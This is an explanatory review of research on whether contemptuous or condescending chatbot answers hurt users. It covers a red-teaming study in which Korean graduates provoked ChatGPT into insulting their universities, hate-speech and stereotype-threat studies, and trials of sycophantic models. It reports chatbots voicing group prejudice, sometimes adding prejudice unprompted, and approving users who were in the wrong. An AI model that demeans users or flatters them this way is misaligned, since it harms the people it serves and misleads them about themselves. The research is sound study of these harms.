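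The size of the effect is uncertain because each version had only about 27 people of each race, and small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. The researchers had also predicted more negative feeling, especially anxiety, but their summary reports only a loss of positive feeling. Five of the 14 replies were wrong, a rate meant to match what Black users experience, but the 35% in the earlier research counts wrong words. An assistant can mishear a word and still carry out the request, so the experiment may have involved more failures than people usually encounter.

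If a few scripted failures by a voice assistant can lower someone's self-esteem for some minutes, a polite answer that treats a woman with schizophrenia as a danger to her flatmates plausibly could too. But the assistant in the experiment expressed no contempt, and absorbed contempt isn't why real assistants mishear Black speakers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* points instead to training data in which white Americans are overrepresented. Removing contemptuous text from a model's training data would not reduce this kind of hurt.

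### Forty-five minutes of insults about one's own group

Of the three studies, only *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) features openly contemptuous text from current chatbots. Kim, Lim and colleagues studied people who look for prejudice in chatbots. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find and fix the weakness. People from a stereotyped group are often better than outsiders at recognising subtle prejudice against it, but the work requires them to provoke insults to themselves.

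The 20 participants were students or graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and often treat their graduates as inferior in hiring and marriage. For 45 minutes, each participant tried to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to express contempt for such graduates. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. In one reply, ChatGPT said that someone who had worked as hard as everyone else and still ended up at a regional university "just weren't as sharp as the others". The researchers counted 17 instances in which a model added a prejudice that the participant hadn't supplied.

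Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the experiment. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations and negative mood by 1.00. They became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities (0.71), and their esteem for their own group fell (0.47). The fall was clearest in how they thought others valued the group and in how worthy they felt as members of it. Their own opinion of the group, their positive mood and their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

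Unlike a *d* between two groups, these figures divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so they depend on how consistently people reacted as well as how strongly. If distress had risen by an average of 5 points on the 100-point scale, and the individual changes had a standard deviation of 2, the figure would be 2.5 despite the small rise. The fall in group esteem was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and with this many measures, one such result could easily occur by chance.

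The evidence that individual self-esteem fell is also weak. The reported statistics imply a fall of about 0.27 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from no change in a sample of 20. A study of that size can reliably detect only changes of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more.

In interviews, participants described feeling hurt, tense or ashamed. One reported a pounding heart, and two felt that their own future might not turn out well. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five people whose reactions worried them. One participant stopped ten minutes early. No participant reported lasting distress, but the researchers offered counselling contacts for only a week and took no later measurements.

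The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the insults caused the distress. The work itself was demanding. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating had larger rises in negative mood. To provoke the models, they drew on their own memories of discrimination and sometimes argued for views they detested. One participant, describing attempts that had failed, said he felt ashamed of having to get ChatGPT to acknowledge that people like him were inferior. A group that did the same work on a stereotype about other people would have helped to separate the effect of the insults from that of the work.

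The selection of participants could have biased the results in either direction. Kim and colleagues asked applicants about past discomfort with the stereotype, which probably favoured people who minded it. They also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma-related stress, and these people might have reacted worst.

Many participants were glad to have taken part. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and most were willing to do it again. Some were proud of exposing the prejudice and felt they were protecting other people from it. One said the replies had hurt and that she was proud of having succeeded. A user who meets the same text while asking for advice might feel worse than the participants did because she wouldn't have that pride, or better because she wouldn't have worked to provoke the text and might see one such sentence rather than dozens. The study can't show which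 difference would matter more.

### When a model seems to speak for everyone

Kim and colleagues' interviews suggest why contempt from a chatbot might hurt more than contempt from a stranger. Several participants thought that the model had learned what most people privately believe and was repeating it openly. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me", one explained, and this made the insult easier to internalise. What a user assumes about the origin of an attitude may therefore affect how much it hurts. These participants made the same assumption that underlies the critics' warning.

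The researchers may have encouraged this reading, because every session began with a short lesson on bias in AI. They draw a different conclusion and recommend more teaching, so that participants know a fluent answer may have no basis in fact. In research on slanted writing assistants, a warning did not protect participants from the slant, although they were forming opinions about public issues rather than reading insults to themselves.

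Some participants felt helpless when a model cited statistics and presented their disadvantage as an unchangeable fact. But many made themselves rate such replies as safe, because they thought their own discomfort didn't make a factual statement harmful. Self-reports can therefore understate hurt as well as overstate it.

Some participants felt both relieved and frustrated when a model refused to write contemptuous text. A few were moved by replies that rejected the prejudice, and took them as a sign that the training text also contained supportive views. The belief that a model's output reflects society's views makes insults more painful, but it can therefore also make respectful answers more comforting.

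### Why the three results are hard to combine

The studies differ so much that their results can't be averaged, and each lacks something that another has.

| | Wang and colleagues | Wenzel et al. | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people met | Stereotyped mistakes in a photo search | A voice assistant's failures to understand | Contempt for graduates of their universities |
| Language model | No | No | Yes |
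| Participants sought the output | No | No | Yes |
| Random assignment | Yes for beliefs and behaviour; in the harm ratings, each person judged several kinds of mistake | Yes, to one mistake or five | No |
| Measurement after the session | None | None | None |

Wenzel et al. and Kim and colleagues measured self-esteem with the same questionnaire and got different results. A few mishearings lowered it among Black participants, while 45 minutes of explicit contempt had no detectable effect on Korean participants. Kim and colleagues suggest that their participants protected themselves by turning a painful experience into a contribution to others. These participants also knew that the text was prejudiced, because they had asked for prejudice. People who think they are testing an ordinary product don't have that explanation when it fails to understand them, and may wonder whether they are at fault.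 But the Korean study was small enough to have missed a moderate fall in self-esteem, so the two results may not conflict.

If the difference is real, open abuse may damage self-esteem less than a slight that the reader can blame on herself. The polite flatmate answer would then be more worrying than it seems, because it treats the woman as dangerous without being asked to and gives her no obvious reason to blame the chatbot.

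None of this evidence shows whether the effects include lasting impairment. Wenzel et al. wrote in 2023 that they had begun a field study with repeated measurements and planned to examine depression and anxiety. Wang et al. called for research on how such effects develop over time.

### Contempt that nobody asked for

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned members of a stereotyped group to receive either demeaning or respectful unsolicited text from a chatbot, and then measured how they felt. Several studies have used parts of that design.

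Insults from a machine can affect how well people perform. In a 2019 experiment described by Gizmodo, 40 people played a game 35 times against Pepper, a humanoid robot that either encouraged them or made remarks such as "I have to say you are a terrible player". The people it insulted scored lower and improved less than those it encouraged, even though they knew the remarks were programmed. The insults were about how they played, not a group they belonged to, and the lower scores could have come from distraction as easily as from hurt feelings.

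More recent experiments have used chatbots, but mostly for other purposes. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) compared chatbots that used aggressive, friendly or self-defeating humour with a serious one to find out how people perceive a chatbot's personality. *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, has a more suitable design. It randomly assigned people to a polite or impolite conversation with a partner presented as a human or a chatbot, and examined their emotional experience, so it can separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of thinking that a machine is being rude. However, it tested rudeness, which differs from contempt for a group, and the flatmate answer isn't rude.

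People who feel talked down to may also reject what they are told. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), an experiment on styles of chatbot feedback, some participants found a blunt chatbot condescending, and one felt treated like an idiot. Most ignored its suggestions or wanted to do the opposite. One said it made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that it was right. Here condescension annoyed people and reduced the chatbot's influence, so a chatbot's attitude could hurt a person and also make them less likely to adopt it. The Koreans who half-believed the insults reacted differently, perhaps because advice about television is easier to dismiss than a judgement one has heard from other people for years.

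The closest evidence on ordinary chatbot output comes from reviewers' passing comments. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), speakers of several varieties of English assessed ChatGPT's responses to text in their own variety. A Nigerian reviewer felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit", and a Kenyan found some responses less friendly. Others were frustrated by responses that imitated their way of speaking, and one Singaporean called an exaggerated imitation "slightly cringeworthy". Nobody had asked the model to be offensive, so these reactions are more like a user's than those of the Korean participants, but they are also much milder. The reviewers were doing a rating task, and nobody measured their mood or compared them with people who had read better responses.

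The missing experiment is difficult to run ethically. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about offensive content and confirmed their consent again just before the session, as researchers should when the material may cause distress. But someone who has agreed to read insults expects them. Wenzel et al. preserved the surprise by using mild failures and describing the session as a product test. Researchers could probably study condescending advice in the same way, with an explanation afterwards, since one polite but patronising answer is much less risky than 45 minutes of abuse.

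## What research on human-written hostility shows

Nobody has tested how unsolicited contempt from a chatbot affects the people it demeans, so the case for psychological harm relies on research into hostility between people. In 2021, for example, Bender and colleagues applied the psychological concepts of microaggressions and stereotype threat to readers of machine-written text. This reasoning holds only if hostile text from people harms its readers and a model's text would affect them in much the same way.

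There is fairly good evidence that hostile text temporarily upsets the people it targets. The evidence for lasting harm is much weaker, and one of the best-known effects has failed to replicate in large studies. The few experiments that compare rejection by people with rejection by machines suggest that rejection by a machine can hurt too, though usually less.

### Fifty-five studies of exposure to hate

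The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025). *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* pools results from 55 studies published up to 2021, of which 30 were experiments and 25 were correlational. It covers 101 effect sizes for 43 outcomes. It defines hate as content that attacks or disparages a group for its religion, race, gender or a similar characteristic, and it excludes research on people who were attacked personally.

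The table gives the main pooled results. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Kind of study | Number of studies | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes toward the group | Experiments | 8 | 0.414 | 0.005 to 0.824 |
| Trust between groups | Experiments | 2 | −0.308 | −0.559 to −0.058 |
| Depressive symptoms | Experiments | 2 | 1.105 | 0.797 to 1.423 |
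| Depressive symptoms | Correlational | 5 | 0.271 | 0.011 to 0.530 |
| Life satisfaction | Correlational | 3 | −0.186 | −0.279 to −0.093 |
| Aversion to the content | Experiments | 2 | 0.031 | −1.219 to 1.280 |

The effect on attitudes is about twice as large as the one Jakesch and colleagues found for slanted writing assistants. It is relevant to what Wang and colleagues call pragmatic harm, since most of these participants did not belong to the group under attack. But results vary so much across the eight experiments that the true effect in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from −1.05 to 1.88.

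One experiment accounts for much of the average effect. It had 96 participants, mostly white Americans, and examined how an outside call for terrorism affected their attitudes toward Muslims. Such a message might make people afraid, which is different from teaching them contempt. Without this experiment, the pooled effect falls to 0.189 and its confidence interval includes zero. Madriaza and colleagues do not think removing it meaningfully changes the result, because the intervals with and without it overlap. But the finding is not secure, since it loses statistical significance when this one study of the eight is removed.

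The correlation with life satisfaction is more consistent but very small. A *d* of −0.186 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.09, so exposure to hate accounts for less than 1% of the differences in life satisfaction between people. Unhappy people may also spend more time in places where they see hate.

Madriaza and colleagues conclude that hate speech does not produce negative emotions about the content itself, and suggest that this helps hate speech spread. Their estimates are too imprecise for such a firm conclusion, since the interval for aversion runs from a very large decrease to a very large increase. Only ten of the 55 studies clearly drew their participants from a minority, so the review also provides little evidence about whether hate speech disgusts the people it is aimed at.

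### A large effect from two small studies

The effect of hateful content on depressive symptoms looks like the strongest evidence of psychological harm in this field, but it comes from only two studies with 187 people in total. The effect size was *d* = 1.105, which means the average person who saw hateful content scored higher on depressive symptoms than about 87% of those who did not.

One was an online experiment in which Black Americans read either hateful or harmless tweets and then reported their emotional distress. The other was a 1996 doctoral thesis on how heterosexual and homosexual men reacted to anti-gay commentary. The review classes both outcomes as symptoms of depression, but distress just after reading hateful tweets is very different from the illness, which clinicians diagnose only if symptoms have lasted at least two weeks.

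The interval is narrow because the two results agree closely, but two studies can easily agree by luck. Two other experiments in the review measured how anxious people felt about dealing with members of the targeted group, and their results differed so much that the pooled effect of 0.92 has an interval from −0.29 to 2.13. An interval from two studies mostly reflects chance differences between participants and can barely capture how results vary with the material, the group and the questionnaire.

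Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects if researchers publish only significant results. Suppose the true effect were 0.27, as in the correlational studies, and each experiment compared two groups of about 47 people. A result would be significant only if *d* were above roughly 0.4, and the significant results would average about 0.53. Selective publication could double the apparent effect in this example, but it would not easily produce 1.1. People probably do feel much worse just after reading hatred of their own group, but we can't tell from this figure how many of them become depressed.

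*Online racism and mental health among Black American adolescents* is a diary study in which young people reported on their experiences and mental health across 58 days in 2020. Black participants who experienced online racism had worse mental health on the same day and the next. Poor mental health did not predict later reports of racism, so low mood probably doesn't explain the link. Something else could still cause both. News of a racist killing, for example, could set off online abuse and also distress people directly.

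The evidence on more serious outcomes is thinner. SPRC's *Online Racial Discrimination and Suicidal Thoughts Among Black Adolescents* describes a survey that found an indirect link between online discrimination and suicidal thoughts, but no direct one. Discrimination was associated with symptoms of trauma, which were associated with suicidal thoughts. Researchers asked about all three at the same time, so the survey cannot show which came first.

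### Violent media as a precedent

Psychologists have long argued about whether exposure to unpleasant media harms people. Craig Anderson and colleagues concluded from their meta-analyses that violent media, including video games, make people more aggressive and less empathetic. Christopher Ferguson ran other meta-analyses and found weak or no evidence of these effects. According to Madriaza and colleagues, Ferguson attributes the disagreement to moral concern about violence and to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results and leave null results unpublished.

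Researchers doing a meta-analysis can check for signs that unpublished studies are missing. Small studies vary more by chance than large ones, but their results should scatter evenly around the average. If small studies with weak or negative results seem to be missing, a method called trim and fill adds imaginary ones to restore the balance and recalculates the average. Madriaza and colleagues applied it to their two largest sets of experiments, and it added four imaginary studies to each.

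| Outcome | All experiments | Without the most extreme experiment | After trim and fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes | 0.41 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| Negative stereotypes | 0.28 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

After the correction, neither effect differs from zero. This doesn't prove that hate speech leaves attitudes unchanged, because the method is unreliable with fewer than ten studies, and small studies may find larger effects for a good reason, such as using harsher material. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory. Yet they conclude that the review "confirms" a significant negative impact, with little indication of how far the estimates could fall.

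Anderson and Ferguson disagreed about whether watching violence makes people violent, which requires viewers to adopt the behaviour they see. It is much easier to believe, before seeing any evidence, that insults upset the people they target. Their dispute is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the findings on attitudes than the findings on distress.

### Stereotype threat and its replications

Researchers can avoid publication bias by announcing their method and analysis before collecting data, then publishing the results whatever they are. They have done this several times in studies of stereotype threat, the worry that others will judge you by a negative stereotype about your group.

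Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson reported the classic experiment in 1995. They gave Black and white students questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test for graduate school. They told some students that the questions measured verbal ability and told others that the questions were a problem-solving exercise that did not measure it. Black students did worse if they believed the questions measured their ability, once the researchers had adjusted for earlier scores on the SAT, the college admissions test (Tomeh, 2022). The adjustment meant that the experiment compared students with similar SAT scores, so it did not show that removing the threat would close the whole gap between Black and white students.

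Many similar experiments followed, often on women and mathematics. In 2005 Johns, Schmader and Martens found that women did much worse on a mathematics test when told it measured gender differences (*d* = −0.82). The *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment in eight laboratories with 1,502 people. Among the 822 women the effect was −0.006, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.14. Women scored lower than men on average, but the description of the test did not change the gap.

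The original estimate came from 45 women. In an experiment of that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it is around 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a smaller real effect would be published only if chance had exaggerated it.

Other large studies are consistent with the replication. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* (Inglis and O'Hagan, 2022) tested whether asking pupils for their gender after a national mathematics competition in Britain, instead of before it, would help girls, and found no evidence that it did. A meta-analysis described in PsyPost's *Largest meta analysis to date* found that the effect was negligible to small under conditions like those of real high-stakes tests.

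Mary Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that critics confuse an experience with one of its possible results. A woman may worry that people think she is bad at mathematics and still do well, especially on an easy test, where the worry may motivate her. Her performance should suffer only if the test is very hard, something important depends on it, and the situation brings the stereotype to mind. Murphy adds that stereotypes about women's mathematical ability have weakened since the 1990s, partly because of this research, so old methods may no longer provoke the worry.

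Each of these explanations is reasonable, but together they make the theory difficult to refute. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the eight-laboratory replication, therefore asks that the theory specify beforehand when the effect should appear. Researchers in the Netherlands had already tested some of the proposed conditions on 2,064 secondary school pupils. They found no effect among the girls, regardless of how hard the test was or how much the girls cared about mathematics.

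The evidence on race is less settled. In *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores*, researchers repeated the earlier design at a historically Black university and found no effect, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. A defender of stereotype threat could reply that the stereotype has the least influence at such a university. Murphy cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effects on Black students persist. Forscher, Taylor and many co-authors, including Murphy, published the plan for a much larger experiment in *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations* (2020). It should help settle the question, but Murphy wrote in 2026 that it was still in progress.

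Part of the dispute is over what "stereotype threat" means. In the comments under Murphy's essay, a critic pointed out that Steele and Aronson had defined it as the risk of *confirming* a stereotype, and objected to using the term for a mere worry about being judged. Another commenter, who had helped develop the theory, replied that its first published version, from 1992, was about achievement at school and did not mention test performance.

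Critics of language models can still cite this worry. Murphy describes nine recent studies with more than 8,500 people that measured it across groups, including groups defined by mental health. The woman with schizophrenia may well become anxious about how her flatmates see her after reading that she should reassure them, and that would be an experiential harm if the answer caused it. But Murphy also calls the experience "nearly universal", and something that happens to almost everybody cannot by itself count as psychological injury. The evidence that the worry makes people perform worse is now too weak to apply to chatbots.

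### The dispute over microaggressions

The flatmate answer looks more like a microaggression than hate speech. It is brief and polite, and a person who wrote such a sentence might mean well. Psychologists also disagree about whether slights of this kind damage mental health.

In *Microaggressions: Strong Claims, Inadequate Evidence* (2017), Scott Lilienfeld accepted that subtle slights occur and can hurt, but found little support for the main assumptions of microaggression research. He argued that researchers had not defined microaggressions clearly enough to study them, and had not shown that most members of a minority find the listed remarks offensive or that prejudice lies behind them. The researchers also relied on people's own reports. People prone to negative emotions may notice more slights and also have more symptoms, which would produce a correlation even if the slights did no harm.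 Lilienfeld called for a halt to microaggression training programmes until the evidence improved.

Monnica Williams replied in *Microaggressions: Clarification, Evidence, and Impact* (2020) that the definition is workable and that the targets of a slight are well placed to recognise it. She pointed to research in which white students who said they were more likely to make microaggressive remarks also scored higher on measures of prejudice. In another study, the link between microaggressions and symptoms remained after researchers adjusted for a tendency toward negative emotion.

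That adjustment addresses Lilienfeld's most specific alternative explanation, though it doesn't rule out others. His point about agreement applies directly to chatbots, since the autistic adults Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the same cautious advice was insulting. The argument about hidden prejudice matters less here, because a condescending sentence can hurt its reader whether or not anyone meant it.

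In a diary study described in Rutgers' *Black Teens Face Racial Discrimination Multiple Times Daily*, 101 Black teenagers in Washington reported their experiences each day for two weeks. They encountered discrimination most often online. According to the headline, they suffer depressive symptoms "as a result", but a diary study can't establish that discrimination caused the symptoms, because the teenagers weren't randomly assigned to experience it. Researchers have also begun to ask about biased software. A diary study of 141 Black adolescents, reported by AJMC (2025), counted biased algorithms and filters among bad online experiences, along with racism from other users and upsetting events.

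### People who read abuse for a living

Content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove, see far more disturbing material than almost anyone else. If reading hostile text can cause lasting impairment, some moderators should have it.

Many content moderators report serious psychological problems. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement did not establish that the work caused these conditions, but a survey by Spence and colleagues (2024) found that moderators who more often saw distressing content reported more psychological distress. This correlation may partly reflect moderators who were already distressed remembering more of what they saw.

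Workers who label text for AI companies are a closer comparison, because they mostly read. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 on Kenyan employees of the outsourcing company Sama, who had labelled passages for OpenAI so that it could build a filter for toxic text. The passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in detail. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Three employees said they were expected to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed this and said the number was 70.

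These accounts suggest that text alone can do lasting damage. Four interviews cannot show how common such damage is, and low pay and poor support may have made it worse. The material was also far more graphic than anything a chatbot normally tells a user who has asked for advice. The Kenyan workers read descriptions of abuse all day and would have lost their income if they had stopped, whereas the woman with schizophrenia might read one condescending sentence in a week. Nobody knows how much the harm decreases with less exposure.

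The evidence is mixed on whether people get used to hostility. Some research links frequent exposure to blunted feelings and less willingness to help. But in a 2025 study that followed the same internet users over time, Barr found that those who saw more hostile content were more likely to speak up against it.

### Rejection and criticism from machines

To find out whether hostility from a machine affects people the same way as hostility from a person, researchers would have to give people the same treatment from both. They have come closest by excluding people from a game called Cyberball. A participant and two other players throw a ball to each other on a screen, and after a few throws the other two stop throwing it to the participant.

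*Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Zadro and colleagues in which people excluded from a ball-tossing game felt angry and reported less self-esteem, control and belonging, even when they knew that they were playing against a computer and that a script determined every throw. Bodily reactions fit these reports. In *Cognitive, Affective, and Motivational Changes during Ostracism*, Kawamoto, Nittono and Ura (2013) measured activity in the brain and in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together while a computer excluded people, and the pattern matched earlier findings on exclusion by humans.

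Exclusion by a machine can therefore hurt people who know there is no intent behind it. It is less clear whether it hurts as much as exclusion by a person. In *Who Ignores You Matters*, 117 people did a simulated manufacturing task with a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot that either included or ignored them. Being ignored threatened their self-esteem and sense of belonging most when the human did it and least when the industrial robot did. An experiment with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, had the opposite result: people felt more threatened when the robot excluded them completely than when a person did. They may have expected a person to have a reason for it, or perhaps they found the robot's behaviour stranger.

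Experiments on criticism at work are more relevant to chatbots because they use words. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, randomly assigned 772 employees to receive nearly identical criticism from a boss or an AI system. In two of the three experiments, people imagined receiving a report that ranked them in the bottom 30% of their department. In the third, they did a creative task and received a made-up evaluation of it. The table shows their average shame and self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability) on scales from 1 to 5.

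| Participants | Shame, boss | Shame, AI | Self-efficacy, boss | Self-efficacy, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 in China, imagined report | 3.59 | 3.34 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| 207 in the US, imagined report | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| 272 in China, real task | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.46 |

In all three experiments, criticism from the boss caused more shame than criticism from the AI, but the AI's criticism left people less confident in their ability. The differences in shame were small to moderate, with *d* between about 0.2 and 0.4, and those in confidence ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers think people feel less exposed in front of a machine but take its verdict more seriously because they expect it to be objective, though they did not measure whether participants saw the AI that way. The last two experiments also asked how much people wanted to withdraw from work, for example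 by staying away. Criticism from the boss increased this wish through shame, and criticism from the AI increased it about as much through lost confidence.

In the third experiment, the effect of the AI's criticism depended on how much people believed they knew about AI. Before the creative task, everyone took a quiz on AI and received a false score. Among people who believed they knew a lot, the AI's criticism caused about as much shame as the boss's and reduced confidence more. Among those who believed they knew little, it caused clearly less shame than the boss's and did not reduce confidence more. Greater familiarity with AI may therefore not protect people from the effects of its criticism.

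Anger may also depend on the source of the criticism. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Shame or Anger?*, found that criticism from a leader produced more shame, while criticism from an AI produced more anger. They attribute this to people having no chance to explain themselves to a machine. But their scenarios described somebody else's bad review, so participants were partly guessing how another person would feel.

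None of these experiments involved contempt for a group. They compared a machine with a person, and most did not include kind or neutral treatment from the same machine, so the work experiments cannot show how much the AI's criticism hurt in absolute terms. They do show that a change of author can reduce one kind of hurt and increase another, which a single question about distress could miss.

### Why a chatbot's contempt might hurt less, or more

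Hostile words from a chatbot might hurt less than the same words from a person, most obviously because a chatbot bears no malice. People also seem to read less into words that a machine helped to write. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that readers learned less about a sender's moral character from messages labelled as written with AI help. Those messages still had a human sender, which a chatbot's answer lacks. The woman with schizophrenia might therefore shrug off the flatmate answer, whereas if her sister said the same thing, she would learn what her sister thinks of her.

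A chatbot's answer also has no audience. Much of the pain of public abuse may come from knowing that others have seen it or seem to agree. In the experiment with hateful tweets, identical messages caused more distress when they appeared to come from several people than when they came from one. A chatbot might count as a single sender, but some of the Korean graduates whom Kim and colleagues studied took its contempt as the opinion of society as a whole. For a user who thinks like that, one answer may hurt as much as messages from many people.

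A user can also leave more easily than a bullied pupil or a paid moderator can, by closing the window. That helps only if the user notices the contempt and has somewhere else to turn. People are more likely to stay when an answer sounds caring or when they have come to rely on the chatbot.

A chatbot, however, addresses its user personally, and the flatmate answer responds to one woman's situation. The meta-analysis excludes personal attacks and covers hatred of groups in general, mostly in social media posts, news and political propaganda. Research on cyberbullying might be a better comparison in this respect. Madriaza and colleagues cite a review in which young victims of cyberbullying were 2.35 times as likely as others to harm themselves. That figure is a correlation, and cyberbullying usually involves someone who repeatedly tries to hurt the victim.

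How human a machine seems may matter too. According to PsyPost's *New study shows that a robots feedback can shape human relationships*, disagreement from a talking humanoid robot worsened relations between two people more than disagreement from a lamp-like robot did. The humanoid used harsh words and the lamp-like robot only moved, so the words might explain the difference. If they do, the finding may also be relevant to chatbots, which have no body but communicate in words.

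Trust could make a demeaning answer more convincing. Readers in the two experiments of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) thought relationship advice written by AI was better than advice written by people and showed more understanding and a stronger wish to help. The researchers did not find that readers lost this preference when they believed a machine had written the advice. Glickman and Sharot found that people deferred more often to answers labelled as AI. Someone who would argue with a stranger's insult may accept the same demeaning assumption in helpful advice.

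Privacy spares the woman a public humiliation, and it may be why she mentions her diagnosis at all, but it also means that nobody else reads the chatbot's answer. When someone posts an insult online, other users can object, and the target can see their objections. If a chatbot tells the woman that her flatmates need reassurance about her, nobody can tell her that this is wrong unless she shows the answer to somebody she trusts.

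## Trials of chatbot tone and of weeks of use

Trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to more or less chatbot use, directly measure how chatbots affect their users, whereas research on hostility between people can only suggest how a chatbot's attitude might. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 show that a chatbot that approves of whatever its users do makes them more certain they are right. Another shows that giving up AI assistants for two weeks makes people slightly less lonely. None of the trials of chatbot tone found lasting damage to mental health, but none lasted longer than four weeks or tested a contemptuous chatbot.

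Only the trials that varied how a model treats its users test whether its attitude affects them. Other trials varied how much people used a chatbot or what they used it for, so their results could come from anything about using one, including the time spent.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

The best evidence on attitudes concerns models' approval of users rather than contempt for them. In a 2026 *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorse a user's actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

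The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or a disapproving model. The table shows how much approval changed their answers compared with disapproval, in points on a 1-to-7 scale. Willingness to repair the relationship covers apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

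| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants' letters to the other person showed the same pattern. Of those who had received disapproving responses, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving model in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the experiment's results apply better to ordinary chatbots than results from a model with a deliberately exaggerated slant would.

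The main weakness of the comparison is that it had no neutral model. Cheng and colleagues left one out because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so part of the difference may come from people changing their position after the disapproving model's replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral model in a related experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation, the sycophantic model had not made users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This experiment measured different outcomes from the study in *Science*, so both results can be right, but its findings suggest that approval alone may have less effect than the table implies.

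It is also unclear who is harmed. A user who feels justified after the chat probably feels better, at least for a while, and the immediate harm falls on the person who never gets an apology. The researchers heard only one side of each conflict in the live chats, and some participants may have been right to feel more certain.

### Tone against content

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. Some people read a warm, informal, human-sounding reply, and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship, and it did not change the effect of approval on either. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Lee telling reporters, "It's really about what the AI tells you about your actions".

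About 400 people read each tone, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one close to the two points that approval added. The label did not change these judgements either. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

If this result applies to the woman with schizophrenia who asks what to tell her flatmates, she could adopt the assumption that she is dangerous just as easily from a clinical answer as from a caring one. Only making the chatbot sound kinder would then not prevent the problem.

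But the experiment compared two acceptable tones and measured how people judged their own conduct. It did not include a sneering reply or measure whether the replies hurt. Tone may affect whether someone feels humiliated much more than it affects what they come to believe. People may also accept a flattering verdict more readily than a belittling one.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the effects of repeated conversations with a sycophantic model. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. All three versions had the same instructions on tone and style, so the trial varied little besides the model's attitude to what users thought and did.

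People who talked with the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.20). They spent no less time with others, their mood was no worse, and they felt no less understood by other people. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

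The researchers think that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends and relatives seem worse by comparison. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but it relies partly on correlations between outcomes that they did not assign. They also chose topics in which the user was doing something unwise, because agreement could do the most damage there. The effect would probably be smaller in everyday conversations.

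Users may still prefer such a model. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The advice seems to have mattered less, since people who chose different versions were about equally likely to say theirs gave the most useful advice.

Here a model's attitude did change how people felt about their lives, but the change was in their satisfaction with other people, not in their mental health. The attitude was approval, which comes mostly from later stages of training, rather than contempt learned from the web.

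### Warm, cold and pessimistic models

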